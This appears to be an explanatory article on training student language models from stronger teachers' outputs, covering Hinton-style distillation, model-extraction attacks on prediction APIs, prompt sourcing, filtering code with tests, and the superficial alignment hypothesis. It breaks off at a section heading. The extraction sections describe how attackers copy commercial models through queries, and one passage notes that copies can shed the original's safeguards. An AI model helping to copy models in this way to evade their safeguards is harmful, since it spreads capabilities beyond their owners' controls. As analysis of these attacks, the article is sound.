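# Training AI models on the outputs of stronger models: how well it copies capability, in conversation and in programming

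## What it means to imitate a model

A language model is a program that continues text. Given a prompt, it computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of one), picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats. The companies that own the strongest models mostly keep them on their own servers and sell access through an API, an interface that lets a customer's software send a prompt and receive an answer. The customer never receives the model's weights (the billions of learned numbers that determine its behaviour) or its training data.

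A strong model's answers are good training material. A developer can send the model thousands or millions of prompts, store the answers, and train a weaker model to produce similar ones. This raises the question of whether a developer who buys answers by the query can also acquire the strong model's abilities that way. Programming could be different from other tasks because a computer can run a program and check the result, which it cannot do with an essay or a piece of advice.

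Researchers call the stronger model the teacher and the model that trains on its outputs the student. The base model is the student as it stood before that training. The usual method is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which adjusts the base model's weights so that it predicts example answers token by token. For a prompt $x$ and a stored answer with tokens $y_1, \dots, y_n$, the training minimises

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{n} \log p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}),$$

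where $p_\theta$ is the probability that the student, with weights $\theta$, assigns to the next token of the answer given the prompt and the answer so far. The sum runs over the answer only: as *SODA* (2026), a paper on training students from text alone, explains, developers leave the prompt's tokens out of the loss. An imitation model is a student whose maker had only the teacher's outputs to work with, and could not see its weights, its training data or its output probabilities.

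### Distillation in the strict sense

News reports usually call this practice distillation. The word once had a narrower meaning, and the difference affects how much information reaches the student.

Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015) named the method distillation in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*. To compress a large network, or a group of networks, into a small one that needs less computation to run, they trained the small network on the large one's full set of probabilities as well as on the correct answers. The probabilities of wrong answers also carry information. An image classifier may give a photograph of a BMW only a tiny chance of being a garbage truck, but that chance is still many times greater than the chance of its being a carrot. A small network that learns these ratios learns something about how the large one generalises.

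Because many of these probabilities are close to zero, Hinton and colleagues flattened them with a temperature $T$. A network first computes a raw score $z_i$ for each option $i$ and then converts the scores into probabilities:

$$q_i = \frac{\exp(z_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}.$$

Suppose a teacher at $T=1$ gives three options probabilities of 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01. At $T=2$ the same scores yield about 0.70, 0.22 and 0.07, so the order of the less likely options has a visible effect on training. In a test on handwritten digits, a large network made 67 errors and a smaller one, trained in the ordinary way, made 146. The smaller network made only 74 when it was also trained to match the large network's softened probabilities. The researchers then removed every 3 from the smaller network's training images. This made it too reluctant to answer "3", but after they corrected the single parameter responsible,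 it recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test. It had learned what a 3 looks like from the small probabilities of "3" that the teacher gave to images of other digits.

An API that returns only text doesn't reveal the teacher's probabilities. If the teacher gave "Canberra" a probability of 0.90 and "Sydney" 0.09, the customer's file contains only "Canberra". The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that the teacher's distribution then shrinks to a single token with probability one, and the distillation objective becomes ordinary supervised fine-tuning on the teacher's text. A customer could estimate the missing probabilities by sending the same prompt repeatedly, but would have to pay many times for each example.

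A model can also be distilled using only the text it produces. In *Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation* (2016), Kim and Rush had a translation model produce a likely translation of each training sentence, then trained a smaller model on the results. They owned the teacher, but the student needed only its finished sentences, so the method works just as well with a rival's API. It is now the standard way to learn from a closed model. *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, a 2026 essay in the newsletter Interconnects, prefers to call the modern practice synthetic data, because APIs don't expose the information that distillation in the technical sense requires. But the looser use of "distillation" is now common, and most disputes over distillation concern training on text.

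### Copying one task or copying everything

*The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes local imitation, which copies the teacher on one task or domain, from broad imitation, which tries to reproduce the teacher across all its behaviours and subjects. *On Extracting Specialized Code Abilities from Large Language Models* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2023) gives an example of local imitation: a software firm may want only a commercial model's ability to translate code between programming languages, and may be content with a much smaller student that can do nothing else. The makers of the early chat models Alpaca and Vicuna hoped to achieve broad imitation of OpenAI's systems in 2023.

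Gudibande and colleagues give two reasons why broad imitation is harder than narrow imitation. The developer has to collect an extremely varied set of prompts and answers, and the student has to generalise as the teacher does to the countless prompts outside that set. A claim that copying "works" therefore means little unless the reader knows which kind of imitation it refers to. Programming is hard to classify as either kind because it is a single domain whose tasks range from ten-line functions to weeks of work on a large body of software. A student that succeeds at the small tasks may still fail at the large ones.

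### Model extraction before 2023

Security researchers studied copying well before chatbots, under the names model extraction and model stealing. Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, attacked the prediction services of Amazon and BigML, using models that they had set up in their own accounts as stand-ins for a victim's. Some of these models were simple enough to recover exactly. A logistic regression with $d$ inputs returns the confidence value

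$$f(\mathbf{x}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{x}+\beta)}},$$

which has $d+1$ unknowns: the $d$ weights in $\mathbf{w}$ and the constant $\beta$. Each query supplies one linear equation, because $\ln\frac{f(\mathbf{x})}{1-f(\mathbf{x})} = \mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{x}+\beta$, so $d+1$ random queries are almost always enough to solve for the whole model. One of the attacks on Amazon's service took 650 queries and 70 seconds.

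Neural networks are harder to reconstruct with algebra, so later researchers settled for copying what the model does. In *Knockoff Nets*, Orekondy, Schiele and Fritz (2018) sent images to a commercial service that describes faces and trained a student on its outputs. The student reached 76 to 82% of the service's accuracy for about $30 in queries. In *Imitation Attacks and Defenses for Black-box Machine Translation Systems*, Wallace, Stern and Song (2020) sent English sentences to the translation systems of Google, Bing and Systran, which returned only text. The English-to-German students trained on this text came within 0.6 points of the originals on BLEU, a 100-point measure of overlap with human translations. Bing's system scored 32.9 and its copy 32.4. The researchers estimated that the data for such a copy could cost as little as $10.

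That result also suggests that an imitator loses little by not seeing probabilities when the task is narrow and queries are plentiful. Among classifiers, the loss varies. In experiments by Orekondy and colleagues, copies trained on only the top label out of 256 reached 76–84% of the original's accuracy, while copies trained on the top five probabilities reached 96%. In *Thieves on Sesame Street! Model Extraction of BERT-based APIs*, Krishna, Tomar and colleagues (2019) used language tasks with two or three possible labels, and hiding the probabilities lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point. This is plausibly because, with so few options, the top label already carries most of the information. A language model chooses among tens of thousands of tokens, so seeing only the chosen token leaves out a great deal of information, but a single long answer contains hundreds of choices to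 learn from.

Krishna and colleagues also found that, for a given teacher, much of a student's performance depended on the student's pretraining, the long first phase of learning from ordinary text. This finding has held up well. Their teachers were built on BERT, a language model that Google had released to the public, and their students started from BERT as well. On SQuAD, a test of answering questions about a passage, the teacher scored 90.6 F1 (a measure of word overlap with the correct answer, out of 100). The student scored 86.1, although its training questions were random words. A student without BERT's pretraining reached only 58.9 with the same sort of questions. It reached 79.5 when trained on the teacher's answers to real questions, so its size alone doesn't explain the low score. A student that started from XLNet, a stronger public model than BERT, scored 89.2.

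Gudibande and colleagues describe this earlier work as training students from scratch. That is true of the translation copies and Tramèr's classifiers. Krishna's students did not start from scratch, and neither did those of Orekondy and colleagues, which began as networks already trained on a large public collection of images. Still, the public models available as starting points in those years were modest, and nobody could have turned one into a general assistant.

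In 2023, capable open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and train further, made it affordable for a university group to imitate a whole assistant. These models already have grammar, general knowledge and a good deal of programming ability, so a developer who starts from one pays only for the remaining training. But the results are harder to interpret, because when the student does well, the reason may be the teacher's answers or the base model, which perhaps needed only a little practice at answering questions. Earlier targets such as translation systems were protected mainly by their private training data, whereas ChatGPT, as Gudibande and colleagues note, also rested on a pretrained model stronger than any that outsiders could download. An imitator now had to make up for a weaker base model as well as for missing examples.

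Copying belongs among the threat models that safety researchers plan against, because it could let developers acquire a capability for less than it cost to invent. Even if only a handful of companies can afford to train a frontier model, cheap copying would spread dangerous capabilities faster than one would expect from the cost of training. It might also spread them without the teacher's safeguards, since whoever owns the copy decides what it refuses and who may use it. Gudibande and colleagues list malicious users, along with academics and commercial rivals, among those with a motive to imitate. Anthropic, which in 2026 accused three Chinese companies of copying its Claude models on a large scale, warned that competitors could gain powerful capabilities in a fraction of the time and at a fraction of the cost of independent development. How serious the threat is depends on how much ability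 the copies acquire, which has to be measured.

### Scoring a copy

Researchers commonly judge conversation by showing people, or another language model, two answers and asking which is better, while they judge programs by running tests. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) introduced HumanEval, the benchmark on which most early work on code imitation relies. It consists of 164 programming problems, which the researchers wrote by hand because solutions to existing problems were already all over the internet and hence in the training data. Each problem gives the first line of a Python function and a description of what the function should do. One problem is to add up all the odd numbers in even positions of a list, counting from zero, so that [5, 8, 7, 1] gives 12. The model writes the function, which must pass every test for that problem,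 7.7 on average.

Running tests is a better way to judge a model's program than comparing it with a reference solution. Two correct programs can look quite different, and Chen and colleagues found that wrong programs often resembled the reference more closely than correct ones did. This matters for imitation because a student model that has learned only what its teacher's code looks like gains nothing on a test suite.

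The standard score is pass@1, the share of problems that a model solves with a single attempt. Chen and colleagues define a general version, pass@k, which counts a problem as solved if at least one of $k$ attempts passes. To estimate it they draw $n$ attempts per problem, count the $c$ correct ones and average

$$1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

over all problems. For $k=1$ this is simply $c/n$: a model that gets 50 of 200 attempts right scores 0.25 on that problem. Their own model, Codex, solved 28.8% of the problems with one attempt, and a version with further training solved 77.5% when it had a hundred. Any gap of that size between one attempt and many is worth remembering when a student improves, because training on a teacher's answers could raise pass@1 merely by making reliable what the base model could already do now and then.

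A program can also pass the tests and still be wrong. *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* (2023) added many more tests to the HumanEval problems, and pass@1 fell by up to 19.3% because the original tests were too few to expose the faults in some programs. Leading models now solve nearly all of HumanEval, so it is useful mainly for interpreting older results.

A raw score does not reveal how much of the teacher's advantage the student has acquired. For that one needs three numbers from the same benchmark:

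$$\text{gap closed} = \frac{\text{student} - \text{base}}{\text{teacher} - \text{base}}.$$

If the base model solves 30% of the problems, the teacher 80% and the student 60%, the student has gained 30 of a possible 50 points and closed 60% of the gap. If the student had scored 25% after training, the result would be −10%. Hinton and colleagues reported a figure of this kind for speech recognition. A single network scored 58.9%, a group of ten 61.1% and the distilled student 60.8%, so the student closed 86% of the gap.

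The measure compares ability, not resemblance. Krishna's copy did nearly as well as its victim on real questions, but on random-word questions like those it had trained on, its answers agreed with the victim's at only 59.2 F1. The measure can also overstate the teacher's contribution. A base model that hasn't been trained to answer questions may fail a benchmark because it rambles or ignores the required format, and a few hundred examples from almost any source would then close part of the gap.

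The fraction of the gap closed stops being meaningful when the base model is already about as good as the teacher. If the base scores 78% and the teacher 80%, solving one more HumanEval problem adds 0.6 points, which is 30% of the gap. If the two scores are equal, the formula divides by zero. Open-weight base models are now good enough that this is a practical problem. When it occurs, the separate scores of the base, teacher and imitating model are more informative than the ratio.

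## Collecting and checking the teacher's outputs

A developer who wants to imitate a model first needs prompts to send it. The developer then decides which parts of the teacher's output to store, and often discards some of them before training. Programming differs from conversation mainly in this last step, because a computer can do much of the work of checking code.

### Finding prompts

Some developers use prompts that real people have written. Vicuna's developers, for example, trained it on conversations that users had shared on the website ShareGPT. These conversations show what people want from a chatbot, and they include its answers. But the developer has to accept whatever mix of subjects those users chose.

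In *Self-Instruct*, Wang, Kordi and colleagues (2022) wrote 175 tasks by hand, each with an example, and used OpenAI's GPT-3 to generate more. In each round, their software drew eight tasks from the pool, six human-written and two model-written, and GPT-3 continued the list with new ones. GPT-3 then wrote an input and an answer for each new task. For classification tasks, it chose the label first and wrote an input to fit, because otherwise it produced mostly inputs with the same label. When the task was to spot grammatical errors, for example, it usually wrote correct sentences. A new task joined the pool only if its wording differed enough from that of every task already there. The process produced 52,445 tasks with 82,439 worked examples.

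Wang and colleagues used this data to train GPT-3, the same model that had written it. Alpaca adopted the method but had GPT-3.5 write the data for a weaker student, so the student learned to imitate a stronger model. Code Alpaca, a set of about 20,000 model-written programming tasks, followed.

Many of those tasks were very simple. Luo, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *WizardCoder*, made them harder with Code Evol-Instruct, their version for programming of a method named Evol-Instruct. The developer sends a model an existing task and asks it to raise the difficulty a little, using one of five methods:

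- add a new requirement, in about ten words;
- replace a common requirement with a rarer, more specific one;
- add reasoning steps, if the original takes only a few;
- supply a piece of faulty code as a misleading reference;
- set stricter limits on running time or memory, though not often.

One of the starting tasks was to write a query for MongoDB, a database program, that selects all documents in the category "clothes". After one round, the query also had to exclude the brand Nike, so the answer demonstrated how to combine two conditions, one of them negative. Using another method, the model might have supplied a query that searches the wrong field, or asked for one that stays fast with millions of documents. The teacher then answered the new task, and the pair went into the dataset. By the third round, the task also included a price range, a choice of two colours, a sort order and a limit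 of ten results.

Luo and colleagues used GPT-3.5 both to rewrite the tasks and to answer them. After each round they trained a student on everything collected so far, and they planned to stop when its score on a separate set of problems fell. To test whether difficulty or quantity helped, they also trained students on single rounds of 19,000 to 20,000 examples. The student trained on the starting tasks reached a pass@1 of 45.7%, and the one trained on the first round's tasks reached 56.1%. No later round alone did better. Rewriting can also change a task's subject. By round three, a Java task about a student database had become one about a library.

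A model that invents tasks from nothing tends to favour certain kinds. To reduce this bias, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Magicoder*, used a method called OSS-Instruct, in which the teacher reads a snippet of real open-source code and writes a programming problem inspired by it, along with a solution. A few lines that read a log file might lead to a problem about sorting messages by date. They made 75,000 examples this way and combined the method with Evol-Instruct to train a stronger version of their model.

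Guha, Marten and colleagues (2025), in *OpenThoughts*, later compared 27 sources of programming prompts. They took 31,600 prompts from each source, repeating some where a source was too small, and had the open-weight model DeepSeek-R1 answer them all. They then trained a copy of the same seven-billion-parameter student on each set. Average scores on three programming benchmarks ranged from 2.2 to 27.5 depending on the prompt source, with the highest from a collection of competition problems. Questions from a forum for code golf, in which people try to write the shortest possible program, led to a score of 25.3, and the OSS-Instruct prompts to 17.7.

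The source of the tasks also matters for agents, which carry out long tasks with software tools. Raoof, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), in *OpenThoughts-Agent*, compared 95 sources and found that the choice of source made the largest difference of any step in their pipeline. On 100 problems from SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing real software, students scored 32% with the best source and 0% with the worst. The researchers also had a model rewrite tasks to make them harder, much as in Evol-Instruct, but none of their methods beat the original tasks overall, and one cut the SWE-bench score from 21% to 11%. Evol-Instruct may have worked so well in 2023 because Code Alpaca's tasks were easy to begin with.

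Selecting tasks that are already hard is an alternative to rewriting, but the evidence for it is mixed. When Raoof and colleagues kept the tasks on which GPT-5 wrote the longest responses, the average score was 17.4, compared with 14.1 for random selection. Keeping the tasks with the shortest responses also raised the score, to 16.0, so difficulty can't be the whole explanation. When Guha and colleagues kept the programming prompts that a model rated hardest, their students improved in mathematics and science but not on the programming benchmarks, where they scored 27.7, compared with 28.6 for random prompts.

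Nathan Lambert, in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives* (August 2026), argued that getting the prompts is now often the hardest part. The datasets contain on the order of a million prompts, and the most valuable ones come with a carefully designed environment in which the student can later practise. In both OpenThoughts projects, results varied with the source of the prompts, which supports his view.

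### What the developer stores

At a minimum, a developer stores the teacher's finished answer. For a programming task, this shows the student a solution and the style, libraries and format that the teacher tends to use, but not which approaches the teacher tried and dropped, or how it detected a mistake.

A reasoning trace supplies some of this. Guha and colleagues trained a student on 12,000 examples whose traces averaged about 11,600 tokens. They then removed the self-correction, which words such as "wait" tend to introduce, shortening the average trace to about 330 tokens. A student trained on the shortened traces scored 19.2 on LiveCodeBench, a benchmark of competition problems, compared with 40.7 for the student trained on the full traces. This shows that a conclusion with a brief justification is a poor substitute for the full trace, though the test doesn't separate the value of self-correction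 from the value of length.

Training a student on incomplete reasoning may be worse than training it on none. *Structured Distillation of Web Agent Capabilities Enables Generalization* (2026) describes students that learned to operate websites from a stronger model's records. They succeeded at 41.5% of tasks when the records contained full reasoning, 33.6% when they contained none, and 31.0% when each block of reasoning was cut to 500 characters. The paper attributes the last result to the student learning to break off in mid-thought.

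Agents also produce trajectories, which record every action and its result. A student can learn from these to run the tests before declaring a bug fixed, or to look in a different file after an error message. Raoof and colleagues had a teacher carry out tasks in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment, and recorded each turn. They trained better students by selecting trajectories with more turns, perhaps because these contain more setbacks and recoveries.

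Instead of recording the teacher's work, a developer can have the student do the task and the teacher grade it. In on-policy distillation, the teacher computes the probability of each token the student wrote, and training shifts the student towards tokens to which the teacher assigns a high probability. If the student writes a loop that stops one item too early, a low probability at that point shows where the mistake is, whereas a failed test shows only that the code contains one.

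This method needs the teacher's probabilities, so it suits open-weight teachers such as the large Qwen3.5 model in *Muted Distillation* (2026). In that paper, when the teacher could read the student's reasoning while grading, the student wrote more tokens after training than before on at least one of two benchmarks. Results were worst when the teacher wrote its own reasoning before grading.

A developer who uses a closed teacher as a grader can ask it only for a written judgment or a score. Lambert calls such graders messy, and doubts that using the strongest models this way would bring a large gain or that the companies in question could afford it.

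### Filtering by running the program

A student model may learn its teacher's mistakes. When one of the Self-Instruct researchers checked 200 of its 82,000 examples by hand, only 58% had a correct and acceptable answer. Datasets of that size are too large to check entirely by hand, so for conversation, developers often have a model judge the examples. In *Self-Alignment with Instruction Backtranslation* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2023), a model wrote an instruction for each of many web texts, as if the text were the answer, and then selected the best pairs. However, a model is likely to overlook the kinds of errors it makes itself.

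A developer can check the teacher's programs better than its conversational answers. A compiler, which translates source code into a form a computer can run, reports code that breaks the rules of the language. A test suite runs the program on chosen inputs and compares the results with the correct ones.

Suppose that a share $p$ of the teacher's programs is correct, and that a share $s$ of the correct programs and a share $f$ of the wrong ones pass the tests. If the developer keeps only what passes, the purity of the data, meaning the share of kept programs that are correct, is

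$$\text{purity} = \frac{ps}{ps + (1-p)f}.$$

Keeping only the programs that pass tests can give the student better examples than the teacher's average work. For example, a teacher that is right 60% of the time writes 600 correct programs out of 1,000. If all 600 pass the tests, along with 10% of the 400 wrong ones, the developer keeps 640 programs, of which about 94% are correct. A student trained on these might in principle become more reliable than the teacher.

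Repeated attempts extend this advantage to harder problems. A teacher that solves a problem only 20% of the time has an 83% chance ($1 - 0.8^8$) of solving it at least once in eight independent attempts, and the tests can identify which attempts succeeded.

But even if 94% of the kept programs are correct on average, the share can be much lower for hard problems. Suppose the teacher's 60% success rate is an average over equal numbers of easy problems, which it solves 95% of the time, and hard ones, which it solves 25% of the time. The developer would then keep about 478 programs for easy problems, nearly all correct, and 163 for hard problems, of which only 125 would be correct. The student has most to learn from the hard problems, but they would shrink from half of the data to a quarter, and almost one in four of their remaining solutions would be wrong.

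Real tests can also be much weaker than those in the example. He, Choi and colleagues (2025) report in *HARDTESTGEN* that 60% of the programs that pass the tests in APPS, a collection of programming problems, are wrong. This can happen when correct programs are rare. If a model is right one time in six and 30% of its wrong programs pass, only 40% of the programs that pass are correct. A teacher that is right 60% of the time can't produce a result this bad, because 60% of its programs would be correct even without a filter.

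In another collection, CodeContests, 46% of the passing programs give correct results but are too slow for the tests that humans wrote. He et al. give the example of adding up the distances from every node of a tree to its root. A naive program that walks each path separately is fast on random trees, which are shallow, but needs about five billion steps if the tree is a single chain of 100,000 nodes. Random tests would almost never include such a chain.

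He and colleagues had a language model write programs that generate awkward inputs of this kind, then ran up to eight human-written solutions on them to find the correct outputs. Purity rose by 11 percentage points on average. Students trained with the better tests also performed better, whether developers used the tests to filter training data or to reward the students' own attempts. The quality of the tests therefore limits how much selection can help, and good tests take work to make.

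### What filtering does for the student

Filtering the teacher's answers is useful only if it produces a better student. To test whether it does, Guha and colleagues collected 63,200 answers to programming questions from DeepSeek-R1. They applied one filter at a time and trained a student on 31,600 of the answers that remained. They also trained one student on a random half of the answers and another on all of them. The table gives average scores on the three programming benchmarks, with standard errors of 0.2 to 0.6 points.

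| Answers that the student trained on | Score |
|---|---|
| Those containing marked Python code | 27.8 |
| All 63,200 | 27.4 |
| Those that a classifier found most like R1's answers to contest problems | 27.2 |
| Those that agreed with the majority | 26.6 |
| Those that GPT-4o-mini judged correct | 25.5 |
| A random half | 25.1 |

Two filters brought a gain of more than two points over a random half of the data, but training on all the data, including wrong answers, brought about the same gain. Filtering by a model's judgment of correctness, the usual method for conversation, brought almost no gain. Guha and colleagues applied no answer filter to their final dataset of 1.2 million examples.

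None of these filters ran any code, so the results don't show whether testing the answers helps. In a separate experiment, Guha and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini write a test for each Python answer and kept the answers that passed. A student trained on those answers scored 36.0 on LiveCodeBench, against 38.5 for one trained on the same number of unfiltered examples, and also did slightly worse on the other two benchmarks. Faulty tests may explain the lower scores, since a fairly weak model wrote the tests and nobody had checked them against known solutions.

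An earlier OpenThoughts dataset checked its programming answers with unit tests and its mathematical answers for correctness. Checking lowered the programming score of a seven-billion-parameter student from 24.2 to 21.8, but raised that of a 32-billion-parameter student from 43.8 to 45.8. The differences are modest, and there is no established explanation for why the effect reversed with size.

Judging a dataset by its purity treats wrong answers as worthless, which may be a mistake. A long reasoning trace that ends in a faulty program can still contain a sound analysis of the problem and many correct steps. Developers who discard such traces lose those steps and tilt the dataset towards easy problems. Wang and colleagues similarly noted that many of the incorrect examples in Self-Instruct were partly right or at least had the right format.

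In another experiment, a student trained on selected answers overtook its teacher. Guha and colleagues had DeepSeek-R1 classify US Supreme Court opinions as conservative, liberal or neither, five times each, and kept the answers that agreed with the majority. R1 was right 73.9% of the time. Training on the selected answers raised the student's accuracy from 27.1% to 81.9%. When the researchers selected answers using experts' labels instead, the student reached 82.8%, closing 119% of the original gap with its teacher. But this was a single narrow task, and the researchers report no student trained on unfiltered answers, so some of the gain may have come from specialising rather than from selection.

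*UICoder* (Wu, Schoop and colleagues, 2024) best isolates the effect of selecting outputs, because it used no stronger teacher. It trained an open-weight model to write app screens in SwiftUI, Apple's toolkit for user interfaces. The model had seen almost no SwiftUI code. It wrote over 100,000 programs from descriptions of screens. The researchers discarded those that didn't compile and used an image-matching model to compare the rest with the descriptions. After removing near-duplicates, they trained the model on the remaining programs and repeated the process.

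Only 0.4% of the programs were kept in the first round. After four rounds, the share that compiled had risen from 3% to 79%, close to GPT-4's 81%. This measure favours the method, since programs had to compile to enter the training data. But six members of the research team compared screens without knowing which model had made them, and rated the new model not far below GPT-4. WizardCoder, which was trained on GPT-3.5's outputs but probably on few SwiftUI examples, produced programs that compiled only 23% of the time.

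The compiler also had the unwanted effect of favouring short, plain programs, because it rejects a program with one error just as it rejects one with fifty. Wu and colleagues found that their model still produced relatively simple programs. Tests of behaviour would reduce this problem, although any filter can select only for the qualities it measures.

Sampling several answers to each question also eases the shortage of prompts that Lambert describes. Guha and colleagues kept the total number of programming examples fixed and varied the number of answers per question. Students scored 26.5 with one answer per question, 27.3 with four and 25.9 with sixteen. A developer can therefore turn one good prompt into many examples with little loss of quality.

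Developers should also filter out benchmark problems that have slipped into the training data (contamination). Otherwise the student's scores would be hard to trust, though filtering doesn't make the student better. Guha and colleagues removed any example that shared 13 consecutive tokens with a benchmark problem or closely resembled one overall. In a trial with 3,092 planted problems, some reworded, this method missed 12. Luo and colleagues instead had GPT-4 compare each test problem with the five most similar training examples.

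### Choosing the teacher

Guha and colleagues found that a weaker model can be a better teacher than a stronger one. Students that learned programming from QwQ-32B scored 29.5, against 27.2 for students of the stronger and far larger DeepSeek-R1. (An appendix gives 19.2 for R1's students, which would make the difference larger.) In mathematics, QwQ-32B's students scored 71.6 and R1's scored 64.8.

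Guha and colleagues present this as a weaker teacher producing a better student, and QwQ does average lower than R1 across all their benchmarks, at 64.2 against 65.3. But most of that deficit comes from science. On the three programming benchmarks the two teachers are about equally strong, with QwQ averaging 59.9 and R1 58.8. The gap is larger in science, where R1 leads QwQ by 9 points on one benchmark and 22 on the other. Yet R1's students scored only one point higher there than QwQ's, so most of its extra ability did not reach them.

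Other comparisons also find that a better teacher helps less than its scores would suggest. When Luo and colleagues replaced GPT-3.5 with GPT-4 in Evol-Instruct, GPT-4 scored 15 points higher on HumanEval, but their larger student gained only 0.6 points. Guha and colleagues replaced R1's programming answers with answers from Anthropic's Claude 3.7, and the student's LiveCodeBench score fell from 34.1 to 32.3. Raoof and colleagues found that the model with the highest benchmark scores isn't necessarily the best teacher for agents.

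Part of the reason may be that a student learns from what the teacher writes, which doesn't always reflect what the teacher can do. In the experiments with web agents, a teacher with a larger thinking budget did not produce longer visible traces. The researchers suspect that it did more of its reasoning internally and wrote out only a summary. Another teacher, Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning-plus, often omitted the markers that separate code from ordinary text, so the evaluation software could not find its programs. Its students scored 0.5 on programming, presumably because they had learned to omit the markers too.

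A teacher can be smaller than its student. Wu and colleagues used the filtered programs from their 15-billion-parameter model to train a general model twice that size, and the share of the larger model's SwiftUI programs that compiled rose from 14% to 78%. The smaller model could teach the larger one because it was already better at writing SwiftUI.

Lambert reports that the best teacher is often "a smaller, surprising model", and that leading open projects have struggled to update their methods to use the strongest models. If so, a developer may not need the most advanced proprietary model to train a strong student. A student's strength is also weaker evidence of which model taught it.

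## What the student learns from the outputs

A teacher's benchmark scores are a poor guide to how much its students will improve, partly because of how fine-tuning works. Fine-tuning changes the student most where the student's predictions differ from the teacher's text, and that text contains no examples of how to continue from the student's own mistakes.

### The loss on a three-token answer

Suppose a prompt asks for the last item of a Python list named `xs`. The teacher answers `xs[-1]`, which the student's software splits into the tokens `xs`, `[-` and `1]`. The student gives these tokens probabilities of 0.80, 0.20 and 0.90, each time taking the prompt and the teacher's earlier tokens as given. The second is low because the student would usually have written `[len` there. The loss counts only the answer's tokens:

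$$-\ln 0.80 - \ln 0.20 - \ln 0.90 = 0.22 + 1.61 + 0.11 = 1.94$$

The second token contributes 83% of the total loss. *On-Policy Distillation*, a 2025 article by the AI company Thinking Machines, explains that training moves the student towards each token in proportion to how unlikely the student was to write it. If training raises the second token's probability to 0.60, the total loss falls to 0.84.

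Full probabilities would also show the student what else the teacher might have written. For example, the teacher might give a 25% probability to `[len`, which leads to an equally correct answer. If the student trains on the text alone, its loss on this example is lowest when it gives `[-` a probability of 100%.

Over many samples, the difference between sampled text and full probabilities disappears, because each token appears in proportion to the probability the teacher gives it. Thinking Machines therefore treats the two as leading to the same objective. But estimating a 25% probability with a standard error of five percentage points takes about 75 samples for a single position in a single answer. Even if an API returned the probabilities, they might be hard to use. *From Solver Trajectories to Teaching Trajectories* (2026) points out that some distillation methods assume the teacher and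 student share a vocabulary of tokens, and models from different companies often don't.

### Drawing out what pretraining put in

In 2023, Zhou and colleagues turned a pretrained model into a capable assistant by training it on only 1,000 examples. They proposed the superficial alignment hypothesis, which is that a model acquires almost all its knowledge and capabilities in pretraining, and later training mainly teaches it which format to use with people. If that is right, an imitation model should pick up its teacher's style quickly but gain the knowledge it lacks slowly, if at all.

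In *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026) made the hypothesis measurable by looking for the shortest program that brings a pretrained model up to a given score. The program might contain a prompt, extra weights or compressed training examples. The loss is closely related to the size of the compressed examples. In base 2, the loss of 1.94 above is 2.8 bits, roughly the information needed to specify the answer to someone who already has the student model.

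The programs were very short. On GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, none of the three pretrained models scored above 29.6% unaided. With a program of 4,358 bits, or about 545 bytes, the open-weight model Olmo3-32B reached 72.2%. When the researchers tried to adapt a smaller Olmo3 model with random weights, its best score was 1.1%, compared with 67.6% after pretraining.

Critics of the hypothesis, including Raghavendra and colleagues in 2024 and Lambert in 2025, objected that scores on many tasks keep rising as the number of examples grows. If the capability were already in the model, they argued, a few examples should be enough. Vergara-Browne and colleagues reply that the amount of information needed depends on the target score. A few kilobytes may get a model to a good score, but the last few points take far more. One smaller model's GSM8K score levelled off only when the program reached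 about 6.2 gigabytes. This answers the objection, but a hypothesis that allows for gigabytes of further learning no longer rules out that a student learns a great deal from its teacher.

The prediction about style has some support. Li, Yue and colleagues (2025) found in *Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners* that after a student trained on a teacher's mathematical reasoning, the tokens that moved furthest up or down its rankings were mostly matters of expression, such as "wait", "But" and "Let". Such changes in style can also affect how well a model solves problems. "Wait" often introduces a check of the previous step, and Guha and colleagues found that a student scored about half as much in programming when they cut the self-correction, and most of the length, from its training traces.

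Evidence on missing knowledge comes from Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* They put factual questions to Google's PaLM 2 many times, with varying prompts, and classed a fact as unknown if the model never answered correctly. Then they fine-tuned the model on datasets of equal size that contained different shares of unknown facts. The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones. As it did learn them, it gave more wrong answers to other questions, and the relationship was close to linear:

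$$\text{accuracy (\%)} \approx 36.9 + 7.3\,k - 8.3\,u,$$

where $k$ is the share of the training set made up of known facts that the model has fitted, and $u$ is the same for unknown facts. In the worst case, the researchers trained only on unknown facts until the model had memorised them all. On questions that it had reliably answered before fine-tuning, it was then right only 55.8% of the time. If they stopped training early, it was right 95.6% of the time.

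A likely explanation is that such examples teach the student to guess, because they reward definite answers that the student's own knowledge doesn't support. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) cites earlier work consistent with this, in which fine-tuned models responded to unfamiliar questions with answers resembling those given to unfamiliar questions in the training data. *How do language models learn facts?* (2025) reports that fine-tuning on new facts quickly damaged old ones, and that mixing old facts back in helped only partly. Stopping early avoids most of the harm, but the student then learns few of the new facts. In programming, a student might similarly learn to call library functions that don't exist, though running the code would reveal the mistake.

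If the hypothesis is right, students should learn unfamiliar facts more slowly than familiar ones, and they do. Scores should also stop climbing soon after a student has mastered the format, but the evidence goes against this. Thinking Machines fine-tuned an eight-billion-parameter model on answers to 400,000 prompts, which is more than any model needs to learn a format. Its score on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, reached 60% and was still rising with the logarithm of the amount of data. The most direct counterevidence would be a student that solves problems its base model can't solve in any reasonable number of attempts, and researchers have looked for this by comparing imitation with reinforcement learning.

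### How errors compound

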